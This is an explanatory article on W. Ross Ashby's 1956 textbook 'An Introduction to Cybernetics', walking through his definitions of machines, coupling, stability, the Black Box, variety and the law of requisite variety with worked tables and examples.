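# W. Ross Ashby's "An Introduction to Cybernetics" (1956): the textbook and its concepts

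## What Ashby set out to teach, and how he defined a machine

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) is a textbook by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named the field, defined cybernetics as the science of control and communication in the animal and the machine. Ashby described it as the art of steersmanship. He wrote for readers who knew no engineering and no mathematics beyond elementary algebra, and built up from there to exact definitions of a machine, information and regulation. The book's best-known result, the law of requisite variety, sets a limit on what any regulator can achieve.

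By 1956 Ashby was Director of Research at Barnwood House, a private mental hospital in Gloucester. He had held the post since 1947, according to his own list of posts, reproduced on the archive site ashby.info. His daughter Jill Ashby writes in *Biography* that the hospital first hired him as a research biochemist to study the enzymes involved in electroconvulsive therapy. Barnwood House was the first hospital in Britain to use that treatment, from 1939, and leucotomy, the surgical cutting of tracts in the frontal lobes, from 1941. Ashby had already published *Design for a Brain* (1952), on how a nervous system could come to adapt. On Christmas Eve 1952 he noted in his journal that, at his father's suggestion, he would write an introduction to cybernetics.

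Ashby addresses the preface to physiologists, psychologists and sociologists who would like to use cybernetics but believe they must first study electronics and advanced pure mathematics. He argues that they need not, because the basic ideas are simple, and a reader who has a firm grasp of them will know which advanced techniques to learn next and which to ignore. At the end of the preface he gives his own reason for the work. He writes that all the topics are means to finding out what principles to follow in restoring normal function to a sick organism which, like a human patient, is "of fearful complexity". He calls the prospect of new therapies a matter of faith, and the chapters contain very little about treatment, mentioning patients only in passing as examples.

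Ashby's teaching methods follow from his readership. He treats all change as happening in finite steps, as a bank balance changes by at least a penny, so readers can answer questions by counting that would otherwise need calculus. Most of the examples are biological. Graded exercises follow nearly every idea, with answers at the back, because he wanted readers to gain a working mastery, not just "a chat about cybernetics". Some exercises are jokes, such as one asking for the cricketer's name for a transformation that leaves the score unchanged (a maiden over), but others get surprisingly far with school algebra. In one, a law raises wages each year by as many shillings as the price index exceeds 100, while the index moves to the level of wages at the start of the year. Wages and the index both begin at 110. After ten years, wages are at 1,540 and the index is at 990.

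The book has three parts. Part One, "Mechanism", covers change, machines, the joining of machines, stability and the Black Box, a system that an investigator can study only from outside. Part Two, "Variety", deals with information, which Ashby approaches by counting possibilities, and leads up to the communication theory of the American engineer Claude Shannon. Part Three, "Regulation and Control", applies the ideas of the first two parts to living things and to the design of regulators.

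### The point of view

In his first chapter, Ashby presents cybernetics as a theory of machines that deals with what they do rather than what they are, unlike books called "Theory of Machines", which are usually about levers and cogs. If a variable oscillates regularly, it hardly matters whether it is the position of a point on a wheel or a voltage in a circuit. He compares the subject to geometry, which once covered only shapes that people could find or draw and now covers a far larger range of forms, with earthly ones as special cases. Cybernetics likewise covers "all possible machines", including those that neither people nor nature has yet made. To the objection that some of these do not exist, he replies that the massless spring does not exist either, yet physicists need its theory to understand a watch.

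The student of a particular machine begins with everything it could do and asks why it does this one thing. Ashby's example is an ovum that grows into a rabbit. Earlier biologists asked why the ovum changes at all, and found answers in its chemistry, such as its ability to oxidise fat and the enzymes that pass its metabolites round a Krebs cycle. Ashby takes the energy for granted and asks why the ovum becomes a rabbit rather than a dog, a fish or a teratoma (a disordered tumour of mixed tissues). He treats this as a different question, without calling the older one mistaken. An answer must identify whatever narrows the many possible forms to one, and a full account of the ovum's energy supply would not explain this. He suggests that cybernetics could be defined as the study of systems that energy can enter from outside but information and control cannot.

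Ashby expects cybernetics to bring two benefits, a common vocabulary and a method for studying systems too interconnected to take apart. Engineers described servo-mechanisms (devices that correct their own errors) in terms drawn from the automatic pilot, while anatomists described the cerebellum in terms drawn from the dissecting room, and neither vocabulary helped anyone see what the two had in common. The new method is needed because scientists had long followed the rule "vary the factors one at a time", which Ashby says Ronald Fisher's agricultural experiments of the 1920s showed to be impossible in some systems, where changing one factor immediately changes others. His examples are the brain, the ant-hill and the economy. Ashby only promises such a method in the first chapter, and he admits that even Part Three provides only its foundations.

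### State, transformation and determinate machine

Ashby begins his definitions with change. Sunshine turns pale skin dark, cold soil warm and an unexposed photographic plate into an exposed one. Each of these changes is a transition, and a set of transitions is a transformation, a table that shows what each member of a set changes to. The definition leaves out the causes. A code that replaces every letter with the next one in the alphabet, so that CAT becomes DBU, is therefore also a transformation, and Ashby doesn't need to know how or why the coding is done.

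Ashby's later arguments rely mostly on two properties of such tables. A transformation is *closed* when it produces nothing outside the set it acts on, and *single-valued* when it changes each member of the set to exactly one thing. The first two rows of results below are Ashby's examples, and the third is the first with one entry changed.

| Present member | A | B | C | D | Closed? | Single-valued? |
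|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to | B | A | A | D | yes | yes |
| Changes to | B or D | A | B or C | D | yes | no |
| Changes to | B | A | E | D | no | yes |

The first table can be applied indefinitely. From C it goes to A, then B, and keeps alternating between the two; from D it stays at D. The second table does not determine the next step from A. In the third, C leads to E, which has no entry, so the process stops. Ashby compares an unclosed transformation to a machine that "takes one step and then jams".

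One of Ashby's exercises shows that closure can have practical consequences. Mr. C of the Eccentrics' Chess Club has a system that prescribes his best move in every position except those in which the player is already mated. Mr. D learns that this transformation, from position to position, is closed, and at once offers to play C for a large stake. D is wise to do so. Because the transformation is closed, every position that C's system produces has a successor. A position with a player mated has no successor, because no legal move is left, so the system never produces a mate and C cannot win.

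Ashby defines a *determinate machine* as anything that behaves as a closed, single-valued transformation does. The members of the transformation's table represent the machine's *states*, which are conditions that an observer can recognise if they occur again. Each application of the transformation represents one unit of time, and repeated application gives the machine's path from state to state. The transformation must be closed because an experimenter can always let a real machine run longer by doing nothing. It must also be single-valued because a determinate machine cannot go from one state to two.

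Ashby's first illustration is a heavy iron frame holding beads on springs. If the experimenter keeps pulling the beads to the same position and letting go, they follow the same path every time. Another is a bacterial culture that doubles every hour, following the rule n′ = 2n, where n is the present number of bacteria and n′ the number an hour later. Two of his other illustrations are transformations that involve no numbers. Before there were drugs for lobar pneumonia, the disease typically took the lung through a fixed series of stages from infection to recovery. In the courtship of the stickleback, as the ethologist Niko Tinbergen described it, each movement of the male triggers the female's next movement, which in turn triggers his.

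In 1945 Ashby had defined a machine as a collection of parts that alter in time and interact in some determinate and known manner. Malapi-Nelson (2015) quotes this definition in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, a philosophical study that traces the collapse of cybernetics partly to its own ideas about machines. The 1956 definition doesn't mention parts, so it also covers a disease or a courtship, but calling something a machine no longer indicates what is inside it.

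Ashby defends the definition only briefly. He says it "works" because it gives what is wanted and nowhere clashes badly with intuition, and that its real justification is the rest of the book. He responds more fully to the objection that most real machines move smoothly, while his tables show change in jumps. He answers that the jumps can be as small as anyone likes, and that in any case people nearly always observe nature at separate moments and fill in the continuity themselves.

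### The pendulum, and what a system is

Ashby illustrates the problem of finding a machine's table with a pendulum 40 cm long. The experimenter draws it aside to 30°, releases it and records its angle every quarter of a second. The readings are 30°, 10° and then −24°, on the far side, so in the table 30° changes to 10° and 10° changes to −24°. To check the second entry, the experimenter draws the pendulum aside to 10° and releases it. A quarter of a second later it is at +3°. The angle 10° now has two successors, so the table is not single-valued.

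The arithmetic of pendulums explains the clash. One of this length takes about 1.27 seconds to swing over and back, and a quarter-second after release from rest it stands at roughly a third of its starting angle, which is why 30° leads to 10° and 10° leads to 3°. But in the first run the pendulum was not at rest when it reached 10°. It was moving through that angle at something like 140° per second, by the usual formula for small swings (Ashby gives no velocities here), and so it went on to the other side. Once the state includes angular velocity as well as angle, the two readings at 10° belong to different states:

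| Angle now | Angular velocity now | Angle a quarter-second later |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0 | 10° |
| 10° | about −140° per second | −24° |
| 10° | 0 | 3° |

An earlier exercise makes the same point in algebra. A pendulum's angle x and angular velocity y change each second by the rules x′ = ½(x − y) and y′ = ½(x + y), where a positive y carries the pendulum towards negative angles. From x = 10, y = 10, the angles run 10, 0, −5, −5, −2½, 0, 1¼. The angle 0 occurs twice, followed first by −5 and then by 1¼. These results don't conflict, because the full states, with velocity included, are (0, 10) and (0, −2½).

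Ashby therefore defines a *system* as a list of variables that an observer has chosen, rather than as a physical object such as the pendulum. The pendulum also has a temperature, a crystalline structure, a film of moisture, some radioactivity, bacteria and countless other properties, and nobody studies them all. In *Design for a Brain*, he had already written that the experimenter has to select a definite number of variables and in doing so "defines the system", a passage quoted in the blog post *ashbys experimental method in design* (2017). *The Action of the Brain* (Greif 2018), which compares Ashby with Alan Turing, describes Ashby's method as following the course over time of a system "as defined by the observer".

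Much of a scientist's work is choosing which variables to list. To predict how a pendulum will move, one needs its angular velocity as well as its angle, but adding the mass of the bob does not help. In Ashby's view, some famous discoveries identified a missing variable, such as Newton's discovery of momentum and the biochemist Gowland Hopkins's discovery of vitamins. Before vitamins were identified, rats on the same diet could behave differently from one another. Often the missing variable is trivial, such as a loose screw or an impurity in the water supply.

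Ashby maintains that every determinate dynamic system corresponds to a single-valued transformation. He says he can be sure of this in a world "full of surprises" because scientists refuse to study any other kind of system. They dismiss a case like the pendulum described by only one variable as chaotic or nonsensical. He writes that "it is we who decide, ultimately," what to accept as machine-like and what to reject.

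Taken as a claim about the world, the general thesis that all determinate machines have single-valued tables is circular. If a determinate machine is whatever behaves as a single-valued table does, and the experimenter responds to every failure by choosing a new list of variables, then no observation could count against the thesis. It is therefore not a discovery that nature is deterministic, and Ashby's remark suggests that he did not read it as one.

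The claim about any particular list, however, can fail, and for the pendulum it failed at once. The experimenter chooses to record only the angle, but can't choose whether 10° will then have one successor or two. Ashby says that only certain sets of facts in the world yield closed and single-valued transformations. This is a substantive claim, because a given object might have had no manageable set at all.

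Any record can be made to pass the test by adding the date and time to the list, because no state then recurs and so none can have two successors. But such a record predicts nothing about the next run. Ashby does not discuss this trick, though his definitions leave little room for it. A state is supposed to be something an observer could meet again, and the beads in the iron frame count as determinate because they repeat their path on each release.

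Single-valuedness, the requirement that each state have only one successor, is best read as a rule of method. Under this rule, an investigator who finds a state with two successors should look for the variable that distinguishes the two cases. Ashby keeps the rule for a practical reason, since giving it up would mean giving up hope of definite predictions. Its weakness is that an investigator can always blame a failed search on a variable not yet found, and the pendulum example gives no criterion for when to stop looking. Ashby does allow the investigator to replace an event on the list of variables with its probability. The colour of the next throw at roulette is almost certainly unpredictable from any list that includes it, but the probability of red stays at about half from one throw to the next, and a system with that probability as its variable may be as predictable as the pendulum.

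## Inputs, coupling, stability and the Black Box

The machines described so far run by themselves from state to state. Most real machines also respond to something outside them, as a crane responds to its driver and a muscle to its nerve. To cover these cases, Ashby defines a *machine with input*, or transducer, as a set of closed, single-valued transformations on the same states, with a parameter that decides which of them acts at each step. The parameter is the input. His standard example is a machine R with four states and three transformations:

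| State of R now | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state under R1 | c | d | d | b |
| Next state under R2 | b | a | d | c |
| Next state under R3 | d | c | d | b |

The parameter could be a switch with three positions. Ashby insists on distinguishing R's behaviour, such as going from a to c, from a change in its way of behaving, which happens when someone turns the switch from 1 to 2. An electrical device may have only a few input terminals, but an organism's input is, for Ashby, every variable whose change directly affects it, including the conditions it lives in.

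One of his exercises is a letter from the owner of a haunted house, who hears two noises, a Singing and a Laughter. In each minute, each noise is either sounding or silent. The Singing carries on as it was, unless the owner plays the organ while there is no Laughter, in which case it switches. If incense is burning, the Laughter does what the Singing did a minute earlier; otherwise it does the opposite. Both noises are now sounding, and the owner wants silence. Written as a machine with input, the house has four states and four input settings:

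| Noises now | Both | Singing only | Laughter only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next, with no organ and no incense | Singing only | Singing only | Laughter only | Laughter only |
| Next, with organ only | Singing only | Neither | Laughter only | Both |
| Next, with incense only | Both | Both | Neither | Neither |
| Next, with organ and incense | Both | Laughter only | Neither | Singing only |

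The owner should play the organ without incense for two minutes, then stop playing and burn incense from then on. Ashby uses the puzzle to support his claim that cybernetics does not depend on the laws of physics. The method needs only regular and reproducible behaviour, which the ghosts show.

### Coupling

Ashby wants to join machines without changing how each one works internally, as a crash does when it locks two cars together. He therefore allows one machine to affect another only through its input. *Coupling* means choosing a rule that sets the input of one machine according to the state of another. The machines must also change in step, once per unit of time.

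Ashby couples R to a second machine, P, which goes from i to k and from k to i. (P has a third state, j, which leads to i, but neither i nor k leads to j.) A state of the whole is a pair, such as (a,i). The coupling rule specifies which of R's transformations acts when P is at i and which when P is at k. The two rules below use the same machines and the same starting state.

| P at i selects | P at k selects | States of the whole, starting from (a,i) |
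|---|---|---|
| R2 | R2 | (a,i), (b,k), (a,i), and so on |
| R1 | R3 | (a,i), (c,k), (d,i), (b,k), (c,i), (d,k), (b,i), (d,k), and so on |

Under the first rule, the whole returns to its starting state after two steps. Under the second, it passes through five states that never recur and then alternates between (d,k) and (b,i). Predicting the whole therefore requires the details of the coupling as well as complete tables for P and R.

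### Feedback

In this example P affects R, but R has no effect on P. Ashby says feedback is present when each of two parts affects the other. Engineers preferred to keep the word for a deliberate path back, such as a visible wire. They objected that on the wider definition even a pendulum has feedback, between its position and its momentum. Ashby thinks the dispute hardly matters, because the concept stops being useful once a system has more than a few interconnected parts.

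He argues this partly by counting. If four parts are joined so that each affects the other three, twenty circuits run through them: six through two parts, eight through three and six through all four. With five parts there are 84. Ashby adds that someone who knew the properties of all twenty circuits would still not have complete information about the system. He is right, though an investigator can learn a good deal from the circuits. In a linear system, the strengths of all the circuits, including any from a part straight back to itself, determine whether the whole is stable, but not the path that each variable will take.

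His other argument uses the system x′ = ½y, y′ = ½x, which goes from (10,10) to (5,5). Raising y from 10 to 12 raises the next x from 5 to 6, and raising x does the same for the next y, so the feedback is positive. The system still shrinks steadily towards (0,0) and returns there after any disturbance, even though the feedback sounds like a vicious circle when described in words.

The example refutes the rule of thumb that positive feedback makes a system unstable, but it does not refute a more careful analysis of the loop. A disturbance of 1 in x returns two steps later as ¼, so anyone who tracks its size as well as its sign will correctly conclude that the system is stable. If each ½ is replaced by 2, the disturbance returns as 4 and the system is unstable. The count of circuits is a better argument against loop analysis because it applies even when the calculations are done properly.

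### Stability and the power of veto

A *state of equilibrium* is one that the transformation leaves unchanged. Ashby tests whether it is stable by displacing the system to another state and following the transformation from there to see whether the system returns. A cube tilted by 5° falls back onto its face, but a cone balanced on its point does not recover. Whether a system returns can depend on the displacement. A pencil standing on its square-cut base may survive a tilt of 1° and fall at 5°, and an engineer who calls a radio circuit stable is thinking of ordinary voltage fluctuations, not lightning. A claim that a system is stable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the disturbances.

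Stability can also be unwelcome. Ashby's medical example is causalgia, severe pain that can follow partial damage to a nerve. He takes his explanation from the physiologist Ragnar Granit, who proposed that impulses cross at the injury from outgoing to incoming nerves and complete a circuit through the spinal cord. The circuit can rest in either of two stable states, a comfortable one with few impulses or an extremely painful one with as many as it can carry.

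Ashby proves that a whole made of coupled machines is at equilibrium if and only if each part is at equilibrium in the conditions the other parts provide. If the whole isn't changing, no part is changing, and neither is any part's input, since the states of the other parts set it. If every part is at rest under the input it is receiving, the whole is at rest too. Each part therefore has what Ashby calls a "power of veto" over the equilibria of the whole.

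R is an extreme case because none of its three transformations leaves any state unchanged. A machine that contains R can therefore never come to rest, so both couplings with P had to end in cycles.

Ashby uses the veto to explain the homeostat, an electromechanical device he completed in 1948 and described at length in *Design for a Brain*. He treats it as two coupled parts. Part A is four needles that act on one another electrically. Part B has a relay and four stepping switches, each with 25 positions. Each position carries a resistor that alters how the needles interact. The relay is either on or off, so B has 2 × 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 781,250 states.

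While the relay is on, the switches keep stepping, so B has no equilibrium; while it is off, they stay where they are. The relay is off only when the needles are stable at or near the centre. The needles on their own might settle at the ends of their scales, but the relay would then be on, and the moving switches would change how the needles interact. The whole device can therefore rest only with its needles central. To an onlooker it seems to search for a way of keeping them there, but Ashby says that in a sense it does "nothing more than run to a state of equilibrium".

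The veto shows where the homeostat can come to rest, but doesn't guarantee that the homeostat will do so. Ashby writes that the whole will go to some state of equilibrium, but a determinate machine can also end in a cycle, which he sets aside when he introduces the veto. If none of the resistor settings made the needles stable at the centre, the switches would never stop. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long the search takes.

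### The Black Box

Anyone who runs an experiment is temporarily coupled to the system, acting on its inputs and being affected by its outputs. A *Black Box* is a system that the experimenter can study only through its inputs and outputs. The Black Box problem came from electrical engineering. Ashby says it sometimes arose literally, when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth repairing. A clinician testing a patient who has lost the power of speech faces the same problem, and so does a child working out how a door handle moves the latch.

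The experimenter decides which inputs to use and which outputs to observe, then keeps a *protocol*, a chronological record of both. In Ashby's example, the Box has just fallen from a flying saucer, and the protocol might begin with a steady hum at 240 cycles per second, which rises to 480 when the experimenter pushes a switch marked K. No skill is needed at this stage. When nobody knows anything about the Box, choosing inputs by throwing a die is as defensible as any other method.

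Ashby gives a protocol for a Box with inputs α and β and outputs f, g, h and j. Each column below shows one moment, in order from left to right:

| Input | α | α | α | α | α | β | β | β | α | α | β | α | β | β | α | β | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | g | j | f | f | f | f | h | h | h | j | f | h | j | f | h | j | f |

The experimenter sorts these by asking what followed each pair of input and output. The pair αf, for instance, occurs three times with a successor, and the next output is f each time. The sixteen transitions fit into one table:

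| Output now | f | g | h | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next output, with input α | f | j | j | f |
| Next output, with input β | h | not observed | h | f |

No cell contains two different results, so on this evidence the Box is a machine with input. If a cell had contained two, the experimenter could have looked for a missing variable, as with the pendulum, or settled for predicting averages. Either way, Ashby holds that everything that can be learned about the Box comes from re-coding the protocol.

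The gap at g may be impossible to fill. None of the observed transitions leads to g, so as far as the record shows, no setting of the inputs will bring the Box back to that state once it has left, and the single observation of g under α cannot be repeated. Ashby calls such states inaccessible. An enemy mine that explodes under examination cannot return to its earlier state, nor can an animal that has learned something. A psychologist usually gets round this by taking a new animal, which works only when the study is of the species rather than the individual.

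Even a complete table would not reveal the wiring. Suppose a circuit conducts only when two relays are both on. Two contacts in series would do this, and so would two such pairs side by side; Claude Shannon had shown that indefinitely many networks can produce any given behaviour. Even the question of which variable affects which may have no single answer. Ashby gives this system, in which x and y each affect the other:

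x′ = ½(x² + y²) + xy + y

y′ = ½(x² + y²) + xy + x

If the experimenter instead records the difference u = x − y and the sum v = x + y, the same behaviour follows the rules u′ = −u and v′ = v + v², and neither variable affects the other.

The two descriptions are *isomorphic*, which means that a one-to-one relabelling of states turns one into the other. Machines built from different materials can be isomorphic too. Ashby describes a heavy wheel, driven through a spring and slowed by liquid, and an electrical circuit with an inductance, a resistance and a capacitance. With suitable values, both produce the same sequence of outputs when given the same sequence of inputs. If the parts between input and output were covered, nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour. An engineer can therefore study whichever is more convenient. Ashby adds that a general-purpose digital computer can be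 programmed to be isomorphic with any dynamic system. Alan Turing had suggested that Ashby simulate the homeostat on Turing's computer instead of building it.

### Simplifying a machine

A biologist who watches a bird build a nest does not record what every nerve cell in its brain is doing. Such simplifications are unavoidable, and Ashby wants to know when they still leave a machine whose behaviour can be predicted. He takes a machine with five states:

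| State now | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | e | b | a | b | e |

Suppose an observer can't distinguish a from d, or b from e. The machine always goes from "a or d" to "b or e", where it stays, and from c to "a or d". The observer has lost detail but still sees a determinate machine with three states. A second observer can tell only whether the machine is in the group a, b, c or in the group d, e. The machine sometimes leaves the first group, because a leads to e, and sometimes stays in it, because b leads to b, so this observer doesn't see a determinate machine.

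A *homomorphism* is a simplification that merges states, and the useful ones, like the first observer's, keep the machine determinate. Likewise, the rules for odd and even numbers leave out nearly everything about multiplication, but they still determine that an odd number times an even one is always even.

Whether a grouping works depends on the machine. Ashby gives another example with five states, also called a to e, and four inputs, in which a, b and c always lead to one another. In this machine, it is safe to merge a, b and c into one state and d and e into another. Merging the inputs in pairs as well gives a machine N with two states, g and h, and two inputs. Under input α, N stays in its current state; under β, it goes to h from either state.

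### The very large system

Ashby calls a system "very large" when a particular observer, with particular resources, cannot observe it completely, control it completely or carry out all the calculations needed to predict it. The term does not refer to weight or physical extent. The sun and the earth together form a small system for an astronomer, who needs only twelve numbers to describe their motion. A family of five can count as five parts or as about 10²⁵ atoms, depending on which distinctions the observer makes. A flask of gas was very large for a nineteenth-century physicist who tried to follow its particles by Newton's laws. The brain, with something like 10¹⁰ nerve cells by the mathematician John von Neumann's estimate, was very large for observers in the 1950s.

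The theorems still hold at this size, because none of them depends on the number of states, but it is harder to know whether a real system meets their conditions. Ashby therefore describes such a system statistically, with a few rules that each cover many parts and a random procedure to fill in the details. For example, an experimenter with a large number of identical boxes, each with three inputs and three outputs, might wire them by drawing cards. Besides saying that the wiring is random, the experimenter must specify whether each card goes back into the pack after it is drawn. If it does, some outputs will feed several inputs and others none; if it stays out, every output feeds exactly one input. The two networks may behave quite differently.

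A large network does not always act as one system. Many variables, including those in nervous systems, change only when a disturbance exceeds some threshold. A variable passes on no effects while it stays constant, so raising the threshold temporarily divides the network into smaller separate parts.

### Memory and emergence

Ashby argues that memory is partly a relation between a system and an observer. In his example, a visitor sees a friend's dog cringe as a car goes past and cannot explain it until the friend says that a car once hit the dog. The visitor then explains the behaviour by a past event. Ashby holds that the visitor does so because the relevant part of the dog's present state is hidden, and that the present state would be enough to explain the behaviour if the visitor could see that part.

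The pendulum from Ashby's algebraic exercise, in which the angle 0 had two different successors, is a good test. Eliminating the angular velocity from its two rules shows that the next angle equals the present angle minus half the previous one, which predicts the whole series after the first two readings. An observer who cannot see the velocity can therefore use the previous angle instead to predict the same pendulum.

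This supports Ashby on the need to bring in the past, but it leaves out that the accident made a lasting difference to the dog. Not every system can keep such a trace, but the machine N can. If it starts at g, a single β moves it to h, and α then holds it there indefinitely, so its present state depends on whether β has ever occurred. A machine that went to h under every input would lose that difference at once. Once the variables are chosen, whether a machine can keep a trace depends on its table, not on anyone's ignorance, so Ashby is right to say "partly".

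Ashby treats *emergence*, the idea that wholes have properties that nobody could predict from their parts, in a similar way. Ammonia and hydrogen chloride are both gases, yet they form a solid when mixed. Ashby replies that this surprises only someone who knows nothing about the two substances except that they are gases. Someone with complete knowledge of the parts and their coupling could predict the behaviour of the whole.

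This is true for P and R, since both cycles follow directly from the tables. But complete knowledge is a demanding condition. Someone who had tested R only at switch positions 1 and 2 could not have predicted how the second coupling would behave, because it uses R3. If some of a Black Box's states are inaccessible, the experimenter may never be able to complete its table. The argument also relies on Ashby's definition of coupling, under which the parts keep their own tables when they are joined. Someone who believes that certain parts follow different rules inside a whole will reject that assumption, and the argument gives them no reason to accept it.

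It doesn't rule out new properties either, as long as they are predictable. In the system x′ = 2y, y′ = 2x, each part settles at once if its input is held fixed, but the two together move from (1,1) to (2,2) to (4,4) and keep growing. Anyone who knows the two rules can predict this.

Complexity Digest's *[Classics] Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022), which presents a later essay of Ashby's, reports that he attributed the homeostat's adaptive novelty entirely to randomisation at its upper level, which could reorganise the lower one, and not to any innate tendency to change. This fits the textbook's account, in which the switches supply new settings and the relay stops them when the needles are stable at the centre. An observer with a full list of the resistors and the order of the switch positions could predict which setting would end the homeostat's apparent search for stability,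 even though that search looks more like a case of something new.

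## Variety, constraint and the limits of regulation

A determinate machine's table gives the one thing it will do next, but to find out what a regulator can achieve, Ashby has to consider everything that might happen. Part Two therefore works with sets of possibilities. He calls the number of distinguishable elements in a set its *variety*. The twelve letters c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a have a variety of three.

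A set's variety, the number of distinct elements it contains, depends on who is observing it. Each arm of a two-armed semaphore can take eight positions, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 combinations. A distant observer can't tell which arm is which. Both arms are in the same position in eight of the combinations, and the other 56 form 28 pairs that look identical to this observer, who can therefore distinguish only 36 signals.

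Variety can also mean the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct elements, measured in bits, so a pack of 52 cards has a variety of 5.7 bits. With logarithms, varieties that would otherwise be multiplied can be added. If a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick (3 bits) but not their sex, and his wife can tell their sex (1 bit) but not their breed, together they can sort chicks into 16 classes (4 bits).

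Ashby uses variety to show that the information a message carries depends on what other messages could have been sent. In his example, two soldiers held prisoner by different countries each send home the words "I am well". One country lets prisoners choose between saying they are well, slightly ill or seriously ill. The other allows only "I am well", so its prisoner's message means only "I am alive".

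### Constraint

Ashby says that a *constraint* exists whenever the variety under one condition is less than the variety under another. British traffic lights, for example, have three lamps. If each lamp could be on or off independently, the lights could show eight combinations, but they use only four: red, red with yellow, green, and yellow. Their variety is therefore 2 bits instead of 3.

Ashby counts every law of nature as a constraint. Newton's laws, for example, exclude most of the planetary positions and velocities that someone could write down on paper. Joining four loose legs into a chair also imposes a constraint, reducing their degrees of freedom from 24, six for each leg, to six in all. Prediction and learning depend on constraint too. Anti-aircraft predictors would be useless against an aircraft that could jump from any point in the sky to any other, and a rat can learn a maze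 only if the maze keeps its pattern from day to day.

The concept of constraint gives Ashby a common measure of how much any regularity rules out, whether the regularity is a law of nature or a school's policy of admitting only boys. It therefore doesn't explain what is special about laws of nature. Ashby uses the concept on the principle that whoever finds a constraint can usually take advantage of it.

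### Why variety decays

A single-valued transformation gives each state exactly one successor, so a set of states can never have more distinct successors than members. It has fewer whenever two of them share a successor. Under the rule A to B, B to C and C to C, the letters BBACCCAABA become CCBCCCBBCB and then ten Cs. Their variety falls from three to two to one. Only a transformation that gives every state in the set a different successor preserves its variety, and such transformations are rare. A large transformation with randomly chosen successors reduces variety to about 63 per cent of its original value at the first step.

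Ashby illustrates how variety can fall over time with a coded message sent to a prisoner as a cup of coffee that is hot, tepid or cold. After a short delay the coffee can only be tepid or cold, and after a long one only cold. The same result gives a more precise form of the old remark that every system runs to equilibrium. An observer who knows a machine's transition table but can't see its state will never grow less certain of that state, and will usually grow more certain. The machine may end in a cycle rather than come to rest.

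A machine with input can gain variety from outside. But if an experimenter puts many copies of it through the same sequence of inputs, the copies cannot become more varied and tend to become more alike. Ashby calls this the law of Experience. He suggests it may be why boys of marked individuality grow more alike at the same school, but leaves the extent of the effect to further research.

### The game between disturbance and regulator

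To survive, an organism has to keep certain essential variables, such as the volume of its blood, within limits. A *regulator* acts against disturbances that would drive them outside those limits. Ashby describes this as blocking variety, so that less of the variety in the disturbances reaches the essential variables. Of two water baths, the better regulated is the one whose temperature record gives less information about the draughts and cold flasks that disturbed it. A tortoise's shell blocks variety passively, while a fencer without armour has to watch each attack and parry it.

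Ashby models the fencer's kind of defence as a game. The disturbance picks a row of a table, and the regulator, having seen the row, picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

To produce outcome a, a regulator should respond to disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. It could force b or c just as easily, so anyone who sets the target for a perfect regulator has complete control over the outcome.

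Most tables are less kind. One of Ashby's has nine disturbances and three responses, and no column contains the same outcome twice. Below, disturbances that can share an outcome stand next to each other:

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | f | k |
| 2 | k | e | f |
| 3 | m | k | a |
| 6 | h | h | m |
| 9 | l | n | h |
| 7 | j | d | d |
| 8 | a | p | j |
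| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | q | c |

Suppose the regulator wants as few different outcomes as possible. Any one outcome appears at most once in each column, so it can serve at most three rows. Nine rows therefore need at least 9/3 = 3 outcomes. In general, with r disturbances, c responses and no repeats within a column, at least r/c outcomes must remain. In logarithms,

V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(regulator),

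which here is about 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6 bits. This is the *law of requisite variety*. Ashby's slogan for it is "only variety can destroy variety".

The law sets a minimum for the variety of outcomes, but a particular table may not allow the regulator to reach it. Enough variety in the regulator is therefore necessary for success but doesn't guarantee it. In this table, the best possible result is five outcomes. Disturbance 4 always produces b, and disturbance 5 produces c or q. None of these letters appears in any other row, so each of the two disturbances adds an outcome. The other seven rows need three more: k for rows 1 to 3, h for 6 and 9, and j for 7 and 8. Stacking three copies of the smaller table, with new letters in each copy, gives a table that does allow the regulator to reach the minimum.

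### The regulator as a channel

Ashby also proves the law for disturbances that keep fluctuating, using entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome, and let H(E|R) be the uncertainty that remains about E when R is known. The no-repeats condition becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). Then

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E).

The first equality holds because both sides are the joint uncertainty of D and R. Rearranging gives

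H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)].

The bracket measures how much the response depends on the disturbance. If the regulator chooses its responses independently of the disturbance, the bracket is zero, no matter how many responses it has. If the disturbance fully determines the response, H(R|D) is zero and the floor is H(D) − H(R), as in the game.

A regulator cannot remove more variety than it can carry as a communication channel. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day. At 2 bits a letter, they send 576,000 bits a day in total, about one-seventeenth of what he needs for complete regulation. Even perfect intelligence would not be enough, because he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

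Shannon had proved a similar limit on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, says he noticed the connection only after finding his own law, and that his law uses more primitive concepts than entropy. The version based on the game requires only counting, not probabilities.

### What happens when outcomes repeat

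The law is often restated as a rule that a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. This drops the condition about columns, and without that condition the rule is false. Another of Ashby's tables shows why:

| Disturbance | Response γ | Response α | Response β | Response δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | d | a |
| 2 | a | a | d | d |
| 3 | a | d | a | a |
| 4 | a | d | b | b |
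| 5 | b | d | a | d |

If disturbance 5 never occurs, a regulator can get outcome *a* by playing γ every time, so one response deals with four disturbances. The rule also depends on there being only one acceptable outcome. If three are acceptable, nine disturbances may need only three responses, even if no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances.

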